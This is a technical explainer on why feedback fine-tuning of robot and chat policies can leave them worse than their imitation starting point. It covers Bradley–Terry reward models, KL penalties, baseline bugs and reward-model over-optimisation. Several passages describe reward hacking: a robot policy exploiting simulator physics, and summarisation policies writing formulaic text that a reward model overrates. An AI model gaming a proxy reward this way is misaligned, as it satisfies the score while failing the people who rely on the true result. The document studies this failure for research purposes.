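# When feedback-based fine-tuning leaves a policy worse than its imitation starting point

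## What does it mean for feedback fine-tuning to leave a policy worse?

Engineers train many robot controllers and chat models in two stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate demonstrations. Then, in feedback fine-tuning, it learns from people's preferences, numerical rewards, or records of success and failure. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), a study of how the first stage prepares the network for the second, describes this sequence as standard practice from robotics to language. The network is a *policy*, meaning it assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. Feedback fine-tuning usually makes the policy better at its task, but sometimes leaves it worse than it was after imitation alone.

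### The recipe on a robot arm and in a chat model

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained one large network, the policy, to control a robot arm for jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. It trained first on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, and then on demonstrations of the particular task. Next the robot tried the task itself. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes took the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these records to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The policy then trained on all the data, with an extra input that marked which actions were better than usual by that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The imitation and feedback stages overlap a little, because the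 estimates are also used in the training on demonstrations.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for chat models. A pretrained model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked the model's own answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning (RL, or training by trial and reward) pushed the model toward answers that this network scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 had not been through the imitation stage either, so the comparison reflects both stages and doesn't show how much the second one added.

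The same mathematics describes writing text and moving an arm. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) maps text generation term by term onto a sequential decision process, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action.

| | Robot arm | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | camera images, arm position, command | the prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | a small movement of arm and gripper | the next token, out of 32,000 or so |
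| Effect of an action | depends on physics, partly random | the token joins the text, with no randomness |
| Demonstrations | recordings of a person steering the arm | answers that people wrote |
| Typical feedback | success or failure of the attempt | a choice between two answers, or a check of the result |

### Imitation, preference and the pull toward the start

Roboticists call the first stage behaviour cloning (BC), and language researchers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both minimise the same loss over a set $D$ of demonstrated situations $s$ and actions $a$:

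$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator did. It has no term for consequences, so a mistake that spills the coffee can raise the loss no more than a harmless one. This stage produces the starting policy, $\pi_0$.

Feedback often comes as comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey for statisticians. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

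$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt would change none of these predictions, so the data determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

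A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Engineers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train it to make the observed choices as likely as possible by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has judged, which is useful but risky because its score on an unfamiliar answer is a guess. The *true reward* is what people want from the policy. The reward model's output is a *proxy reward*, as is any programmed score optimised in its place.

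In the second stage the optimiser raises the reward while paying a price for moving away from a reference policy, normally $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over the new policy's own outputs, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours outputs that $\pi_0$ rarely produced. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its start. (Liu and colleagues write τ for this weight, and some robotics papers write α.)

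On paper this objective rules out the very failure at issue. The starting policy pays no penalty, so its value under the objective is simply its average reward. The best policy $\pi^*$ must do at least as well after paying its own penalty, and it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$$

*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), a study of RL for simulated robot hands and arms, cites the same kind of guarantee for control. The guarantee applies to whatever score the formula uses. A policy can still get worse if that score differs from the true reward, if the optimiser never reaches the maximum, or if people judge the policy on situations that the training average left out.

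In robot control the score in the formula is usually the output of a *critic*. A critic is a network that estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from there on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k} r_{k}\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. A reward model stands in for human judgement of an output, whereas a critic forecasts where an action will lead, and the policy (the *actor*, in this setting) shifts toward the actions with the highest forecasts. Even a flawless reward signal does not make the forecasts right. Many algorithms start the critic from random weights, and Palenicek and colleagues trace the loss of cloned skill to exactly this: a good clone is not the policy that a random critic rates highest, so the first updates train the skill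 away.

*Coverage* is the amount of probability that the data or the starting policy gives to the actions a good policy would take. Amin and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalised objective as $\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. If $\pi_0$ gives an action zero probability, so does $\hat\pi$, however large the advantage. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because RL learns from the policy's own attempts, which rarely include those actions. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Limozin, Durech and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. After a proper imitation stage, RL began at about 60% of the training reward. Two methods that blended imitation and RL from the outset began near zero and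 never passed 30% in 500 steps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that the more problems a model can solve in $k$ attempts before RL (pass@k), the more it can solve afterwards. Researchers still dispute whether RL ever enables a model to solve problems it could not already solve by repeated sampling. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites one count in which only the RL-trained model could solve 0–1% of the problems on two maths benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts allowed, and another result in which prolonged training did enlarge the set of solvable problems.

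### What counts as worse

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy over the situations it will meet in use. Fine-tuning has degraded the policy if $J(\pi) < J(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the imitation policy it started from. Experimenters can't measure $J$ directly, so they need a substitute measure that the optimiser did not train on, because a rise in the training reward shows only that the optimiser works.

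Whether a policy has improved can depend on what counts as the true reward. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) compared several RL methods on opening a simulated door with a robot hand. The cloned policy succeeded half the time. WSRL, a rival method that starts from a policy trained by RL on recorded data, reached a perfect score within 300,000 steps, but videos showed that it had learned to exploit the simulator with motions that would not be feasible in the real world. WSRL doubled the clone's performance if simulated openings are the true reward, but its perfect score is not evidence of improvement if the aim is a robot that opens real doors.

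Chat models have a subtler version of the same gap. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the people who judge the finished model may not be the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, so the reward in evaluation can differ from the reward in training.

Test results can also leak into training through the choice of which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, to report. Someone who saves fifty copies and keeps the one with the best test score has optimised on the test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) chose its checkpoint by accuracy on a validation split of the training problems and kept the competition problems for the final measurement. *Z-1* (2026), which fine-tuned a robot policy on simulated kitchen tasks, likewise used no final evaluation runs for training or for selecting its components. Dodeja and colleagues were less strict on their real robot and reported the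 best checkpoint of each run. This favours the fine-tuned policy and can hide a late decline. With 20 trials per method, a small difference could also be due to chance.

### Four patterns of loss

In the mildest pattern, performance drops and then recovers. On two of the four simulated hand tasks used by Palenicek and colleagues, the clone already performed at expert level. With the standard RL methods, the policy lost that skill once RL began and needed between 100,000 and a million interactions to return to the clone's level. Because performance ends high, final scores alone would not show the drop.

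A temporary drop in performance becomes a final loss if the training budget runs out before the policy recovers. Dodeja and colleagues tested IBRL, a method that keeps the clone, trains a new policy beside it, and at each step executes whichever of the two proposed actions a critic rates higher. On a task that involves fitting a square nut onto a peg, the clone succeeded 58% of the time, while IBRL succeeded 0% of the time after 100,000 steps, 72% after 300,000 and 94% after 500,000. On a task of sorting a can into a bin, the clone succeeded 60% of the time, while IBRL rose from 2% to 32% to 54% and had still not caught up when the experiment stopped. The 54% figure has an uncertainty of 18 points, so IBRL may have matched the clone by then. If training had stopped at 100,000 steps, however, IBRL would have finished far below the clone on both tasks.

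In another setting, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, found that the result depended on how long fine-tuning ran. Their starting policies were not pure clones but came from offline RL, which learns from recorded data with rewards attached. Training them for another 400,000 to 450,000 steps with the same algorithm lowered the average score in almost all of twelve simulated environments. In one kitchen task it fell from 146 to 56, on a scale where 100 marks a policy trained by ordinary RL alone for the whole training budget. Earlier studies had reported that this kind of fine-tuning helps, but they had allowed a million steps. When Su and colleagues extended their runs to a million steps on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the score dropped sharply, then recovered and finished above its start. Some of the disagreement about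 whether fine-tuning hurts therefore comes from measuring policies after different amounts of training.

More training does not rescue a policy whose performance rises and then falls. In *PACT* (2026), a study of safety training for robot manipulation, several comparison methods reached moderate success rates in their first iterations and then deteriorated, two of them to nearly zero. The researchers left these methods out of their main comparison, reasoning that collapsed policies can't be meaningfully evaluated, and put the figures in an appendix. That is sensible for a paper about something else, but if the practice is common, the main tables of the literature will understate how often fine-tuning fails. Language models trained against a reward model can go through a related stage, called *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward declines.

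Finally, a policy can improve on its target and get worse elsewhere. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that when RL followed SFT on maths problems, the model became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32, as its answers concentrated on fewer approaches. Applying RL directly to the pretrained model, without SFT, improved both measures, so RL does not always cause this loss. Whether the loss counts as degradation depends on how the model is used. A student who asks once is better off, while a system that generates 32 solutions and passes them to an automatic checker is worse off. Similarly, a driving policy's preference score can rise while its accuracy falls, and abilities that the feedback doesn't cover can decline unnoticed.

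### Why a dip matters on a real arm

In simulation, a dip in performance uses up computer time, but on hardware the bad actions can also damage the gripper and table. Dodeja and colleagues trained a seven-jointed Franka arm to insert a peg, assemble plumbing pipe and sort parts into a tray. A person reset the scene after each attempt and signalled success by hand. Each method had up to 2.5 hours, or at most 80,000 steps. Palenicek and colleagues found that recovery in simulation took 100,000 to a million interactions, and by that measure the training on the arm was too short to recover from a dip. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differ, but the results on the arm are consistent with it. Even with demonstrations in its memory, IBRL had zero success on pipe assembly and parts sorting, well below the clone it had started with.

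The peg task is more telling because IBRL's final score matched that of Q2RL, the method Dodeja and colleagues propose. Yet twice during IBRL's training, the arm pressed against the board so hard that the robot faulted, even though the team had tuned the controller beforehand. Q2RL caused no such fault, which the team attributes to how it keeps early behaviour close to the clone's. On a physical robot, the worst performance during training therefore matters in its own right, and an average over the finished policy does not measure it.

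### How a weak baseline misleads

All of these judgements compare the fine-tuned policy with $\pi_0$, so any error in training or measuring $\pi_0$ affects them too. Limozin and colleagues showed in 2026 that such errors can be large. They audited "mixed-policy" methods, which blend imitation and RL in one stage. Papers on these methods had reported better results on maths problems than SFT followed by RL, but many of them relied on SFT baselines from shared open-source software that had two bugs.

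The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Such libraries save memory by splitting each batch of examples into micro-batches, computing the direction in which the network should change for each one, and adding these up before updating the network. Under one memory-saving setting, only the first micro-batch's contribution reached the optimiser, and DeepSpeed gave no error message. The smaller bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. A mini-batch with 100 answer tokens therefore counted as much as one with 1,000, so each of its tokens had ten times the weight.

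Limozin and colleagues retrained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug repaired in turn, three times per configuration, and averaged its scores over six benchmarks.

| Imitation stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Only the optimiser repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate framework, well-chosen settings | 53.8 |
| Separate framework, settings from one rival paper | 48.3 |

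The difference in the last row comes from hyperparameters, not a bug. One mixed-policy paper trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used and a batch twice as large, and those settings alone lowered the average from 53.8 to 48.3. (The match with the first row is a coincidence.) The rival method scored 55.9 on these benchmarks, so its lead over imitation was 7.6 points against the weak baseline and 2.1 against the sound one.

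An error of this kind makes the feedback stage look better than it is and hides degradation. Suppose that fine-tuning produced a policy with a score of 51. Against a baseline of 48.3, it would appear to have gained 2.7 points, even though it scores 3 points below what correct imitation achieves alone. The error still hides degradation when RL starts from the faulty checkpoint and improves on it, because part of RL's gain is improvement that the first stage should have produced. In the published comparisons, the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the SFT scores, because the mixed-policy methods used a framework without the bug.

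In the audit's corrected pipeline, RL improved the SFT policy rather than damaging it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and no KL penalty in the RL stage, scores rose from 52.2 after SFT to 57.0 after RL on six maths benchmarks, and from 52.4 to 59.9 on three tests of science and general knowledge. The best published mixed-policy average on the same maths benchmarks was 53.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected pipeline rose from 33.9 to 43.7 on five maths benchmarks, where the best mixed-policy method averaged 21.5. The auditors trained both models only on maths problems, and they could not fully confirm how the SFT baselines for two of the rival methods were produced.

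Faulty measurement can make a loss from fine-tuning look like a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on RL for language models, one of which had reported a 21.4-point gain on a maths benchmark from random rewards. Most of the seven gave the model before RL a score well below the figure in official releases or standardised tests, because of factors such as answer formats, sampling settings and length limits. In quite a few cases, the model after RL scored lower than the properly measured model before it, so the apparent gain may have hidden a loss. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that some papers also allow the RL-trained model many tries per problem and the base model only one or a few, and that several prominent gaps shrink or disappear under matched conditions.

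The opposite error is to report a degradation that did not occur. This can happen when the starting policy is tested under more favorable conditions, such as more attempts, a better prompt, or a more lenient answer checker. The review by Chandak and colleagues is open to this objection because it compared the papers' own scores after RL with scores before RL from other sources. A test procedure that raises the starting model's score might also raise the fine-tuned model's. Settling the question would require testing both policies with the same procedure, which is why the reviewers asked for the release of trained models and individual outputs.

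The baseline problem also arises in robotics. Dodeja and colleagues set out to improve clones that fall short, and theirs placed the can correctly 60% of the time. Q2RL finished at about 85%, which is a clear gain over that clone. But it is quite possibly worse than the clone Palenicek and colleagues had on nominally the same benchmark task, which performed close to expert level.

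## How can optimising a learned reward make the true result worse?

Comparing a policy with a sound baseline shows whether fine-tuning has lowered the true reward, but not how successful optimisation could have done so. The guarantee for the KL-penalised optimum covers only the proxy reward. If training reaches that optimum and people still judge the policy worse than its imitation starting point on the training prompts, the cause must be the gap between the proxy and true rewards, and how that gap changes as the policy changes.

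### True gain equals proxy gain minus the growth of the error

Write $r$ for the true reward of an answer, $\hat r$ for the proxy reward, and $e=\hat r-r$ for the proxy's error. Averages add up, so for any fine-tuned policy $\pi$

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}_{\text{true gain}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]}_{\text{proxy gain}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big)}_{\text{growth of the error}}$$

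Engineers can measure how much the proxy reward rises during training, but they need fresh judgements of true quality to measure how much its error grows. An error of constant size cancels out, so a reward model that overrates every answer by 10 points does no harm. The error matters when the reward model overrates the new policy's answers by more than it overrated the old policy's. Optimisation tends to cause this because it favours answers with high proxy reward, and overrating an answer raises its proxy reward. The policy ends up worse than it started exactly when the error has grown by more than the proxy reward has.

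Does training at least set off in the right direction? Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the KL-penalised optimum for language models. It has the same form as the one for robot control, with the proxy reward in place of the advantage:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Differentiating the average true reward with respect to $1/\beta$, which is zero at $\pi_0$ and grows as the penalty loosens, gives

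$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid x)}(r,\hat r)\big]$$

The covariance is positive if answers with an above-average proxy reward tend to have an above-average true reward too. The policy starts at $\pi_0$, so the first small step raises the average true reward if the two rewards covary positively over the answers $\pi_0$ produces, and lowers it if they covary negatively. Since $\hat r=r+e$, this covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,e)$. The first step therefore does harm only if the error covaries negatively with the true reward and the magnitude of that covariance exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(r)$.

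The covariance compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model that can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but not good answers from bad, may agree well with people across answers to different prompts and still give the policy no useful training signal. The covariance also depends on the current policy. As training shifts probability to other answers, those answers count for more in the covariance, so a proxy that tracked the true reward well at $\pi_0$ can come to track it badly. The true reward peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

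### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under $\pi_0$ | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The proxy scores A and B exactly right but C 6 points too high. It looks excellent on samples from the starting policy $\pi_0$, where it correctly orders all but about 1 in 250 pairs of different answers. A batch of 100 sampled answers has less than a 1 in 10 chance of containing C.

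Applying the formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives these policies:

| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from $\pi_0$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.754 | 0.7475 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.435 | 0.005 | 0.797 | 0.767 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.608 | 0.368 | 0.024 | 0.889 | 0.743 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.169 | 0.371 | 2.029 | −0.198 | 1.97 |

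The covariance under $\pi_0$ is positive, about 0.054, so the true reward rises at first. Probability moves from B to the better answer A, and the true reward peaks at 0.768 near $\beta=1.7$. By $\beta=1$ it is just below its starting value, and by $\beta=0.5$ it has fallen far below it. The proxy reward rises throughout. Between the start and $\beta=0.5$ it gains 1.275, but the average error grows by 2.221, so the true reward falls by about 0.95.

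C takes over so abruptly because the formula multiplies its odds against A by $e^{3/\beta}$, where 3 is C's lead over A in proxy reward. That factor is about 4.5 at $\beta=2$, 20 at $\beta=1$ and 403 at $\beta=0.5$, where an answer that $\pi_0$ gives once in a thousand attempts becomes more than a third of the output.

The size of the proxy's mistake matters as well as its rarity. If C's proxy reward were above about 23.5 instead of 4, the covariance under $\pi_0$ would be negative and even the smallest step would lower the true reward. The proxy would still rank the three answers in the same order, so its accuracy on pairs would not change. Reward models are usually tested by their accuracy on held-out pairs, so a model can score well and still be dangerous to optimise.

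### The rise and fall of a known true reward

Nobody can list the errors of a real reward model in this way, and paying people to judge every stage of every training run is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

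The policies were GPT-3-style models first trained to imitate InstructGPT's human demonstrations, so their starting point is a $\pi_0$ as defined here. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward scale so that the starting policy scores zero on average. A policy with a negative gold score is therefore worse than imitation alone.

They compared two ways of optimising. One was RL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Most of these runs used no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the network unchanged but still amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 nats for $n=100$.

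In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how quickly the true reward improves at first, and $b$ how strongly the damage builds up. (The paper calls them α and β; the letters here avoid a clash with the KL weight.) The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still predicted the score when they tested it at up to 60,000 samples. Mroueh gives the square root a theoretical basis by proving that if the rewards of $\pi_0$'s answers have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

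In the RL runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore delayed the decline and raised the peak, but did not speed up the early gains. More training data also helped, once there were enough comparisons for the proxy to beat chance. Using a larger policy gave no extra protection against the proxy's errors. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

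### How far past the peak is the starting level?

A decline in the gold score from its peak is over-optimisation, but the policy is still better than $\pi_0$ until the score falls back to zero. The fitted curves show how far past the peak that happens.

For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$. The distance doubles between these points, so the KL quadruples. For RL, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$ and returns to zero where $\log d=a/b$. Between these points, $d$ grows by a factor of $e\approx 2.72$ and the KL by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$.

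| | Best-of-$n$ | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the true reward | $d=a/2b$ | $d=e^{\,a/b-1}$ |
| Return to the starting level | $d=a/b$ | $d=e^{\,a/b}$ |
| KL at the return, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

A factor of 4 in KL corresponds to a much larger factor in samples, because the KL of best-of-$n$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the true reward peaks at $n=100$, it returns to zero at roughly 5 million samples per prompt, which few people would draw by accident. Gao and colleagues drew 60,000 samples, so they could have seen the curve return to zero only if it had peaked by about $n=32$.

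RL has no such natural brake. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By the fitted curve, a run whose true reward peaks after 1,000 steps would be back at its starting level after about 2,700. An engineer could easily run those extra steps by leaving a healthy-looking run going overnight. However, RL uses much more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, about ten times as much according to a lecture in RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, so a safe KL for one method may not be a safe KL for the other.

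These crossing points are calculated from the formulas, not observed in policies that ended up worse than imitation. Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall, and the predicted peaks, but don't state which runs finished below zero. Their RL formula also does not hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. Taken literally, it sends every run with a positive $b$ below zero eventually, but that may take more training than anyone would do. According to the lecture in RLHF Book, the RL curves turn down much more sharply for the small reward models, which fits the larger $b$ that Gao and colleagues found for those models.

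Later work often has the same limitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer, and tested them on questions outside the training data. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them was 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Over-optimisation is therefore not limited to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. But the medical model's drop of about 3 points very likely left some of its earlier gain in place, and the science model ended worse than it started only if it had gained less than 22 points before the peak.

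### Random error shrinks the gain but does not reverse it

It is tempting to explain the decline by saying that reward models are noisy. Noise of the simplest kind cannot produce it. Suppose that over the answers of $\pi_0$ the true reward $r$ follows a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the error is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Gao and colleagues show that the average true reward of answers with proxy reward $c$ is then

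$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid \hat r=c]=\mathbb{E}[r]+\big(c-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward means a higher expected true reward. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of every proxy gain is real. If it has nine times the variance, a tenth is real. Selecting hard on such a proxy produces answers that are worse than their scores suggest but still better than before. The same formula holds approximately for small bounded noise.

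At a given $\beta$, the KL-penalised optimum raises the average proxy reward by $(\sigma^2+\tau^2)/\beta$ and the average true reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The true gain is the same as with a perfect proxy, but the noise moves the policy further from its starting point, because part of the shift is towards outputs whose proxy reward is too high by chance. For a fixed KL, the true gain is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}$, so noise as large as the signal leaves 71% of the noise-free gain.

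Independence is a strong assumption. The reward model's errors are fixed once training has finished, and for a prompt with only a few plausible answers, they can be negatively correlated with the true reward by chance. These chance correlations average out over many prompts and answers. The argument also depends on the Gaussian's thin tails, because occasional very large errors can break it and limit what a KL penalty can do.

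Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than this kind of noise was at work, because the gold scores in their experiments did turn down. They attribute this mainly to the policy leaving the region where the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even though extra length stops helping at some point beyond the data. They report seeing this behaviour in other experiments with the same setting, where optimised policies wrote long answers when short ones would have been preferable. In terms of the identity, the error now depends on where the policy goes and grows in the direction the policy moves.

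### Scoring unfamiliar answers with caution

How, then, should a reward model score an answer unlike anything people have compared? One principled choice is the posterior mean, which is the average of the true reward over all the possibilities that the data leave open:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid T\big]$$

where $T$ stands for the comparisons collected. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this proxy in an appendix proof. They show that for every policy chosen on the basis of $T$, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward. Given the data, the policy's choices carry no further information about $r$, so the calculation can replace $r$ by its conditional mean without changing the average. The starting policy obeys the same equality. The expected growth of the error is then zero, and an optimiser that raises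 the proxy raises the expected true reward by the same amount.

This holds on average over the truths compatible with the data, so it can still fail in an individual run. It also does not require an accurate proxy. In the example with three answers, suppose nobody had compared C and the reward model gave it 0.75, midway between A and B, instead of 4. That score is still 2.75 points too high, but the true reward of the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ rises from −0.198 to 0.863 because the proxy no longer draws the policy toward C.

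Ordinary reward models are trained to make the observed choices as likely as possible, so their scores are not posterior means. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if each answer can have its own score, raising the score of an answer that won its only comparison always improves the fit. Real networks share parameters between answers and stop training early, which limits how high such scores go, but nothing in the loss pulls the score of a barely tested answer toward the average.

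The equality also rests on assumptions that a real pipeline may not meet. Aouad and colleagues model true rewards as independent draws from one Gaussian. They also assume that the people collecting comparisons choose the pairs without knowing the rewards, and that the prompts met in use are independent of both the rewards and the comparisons. When they plotted real gold scores for four test prompts, none followed a Gaussian closely. The equality does not depend on that shape, but the averaging must use the right prior, which no one has for human preferences.

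Aouad and colleagues also assume that the starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning that its choices are independent of which answers are good. This assumption fails for an imitation policy, which rarely gives answer C because the demonstrators did not write answers like C, and that is evidence that C is bad. A posterior mean computed from comparisons alone leaves out this evidence. If a decent demonstrated answer loses to a slightly better one, its estimated reward can drop below the prior average, and so below that of a bad answer that was never compared. Optimising this proxy then replaces the decent answer with the bad one, even though the reward model was inferred correctly from the comparisons. Conditioning on the demonstrations as well as the comparisons would, in theory, restore the equality.

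Together, the two arguments imply that optimising an imperfect proxy lowers the true reward on average only if the proxy is biased toward answers the optimiser can reach, or too confident about answers that people have hardly tested.

### What over-optimised summaries looked like

Evidence from human judges predates the synthetic experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. The policies first learned to imitate summaries written by the original posters, and were then trained by PPO on a reward model learned from human comparisons. With moderate optimisation, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. These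 successful policies were not especially close to their starting points, as the 1.3-billion-parameter policy had moved 18 nats and a larger one 14.

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of theirs, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

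At a KL of about 250 nats, the policy wrote in a strange, formulaic style. Its summary of a post about a worker whose replacement watched Netflix all day began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Nearly every published sample describes a stubborn person and a rejected compromise, mentions negative effects, swears about a "policy", and closes with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of the post.

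The labels listed for that reward model add up to about 47,000 comparisons, so a simple lack of feedback does not explain this. But only about 2,600 of them, or 5.5%, involved a summary from an RL-trained policy, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its starting point. The rest compared summaries that were written by humans, generated by supervised models, or selected from those models' outputs. At 250 nats, the reward model was scoring a kind of text that no labeller had judged.

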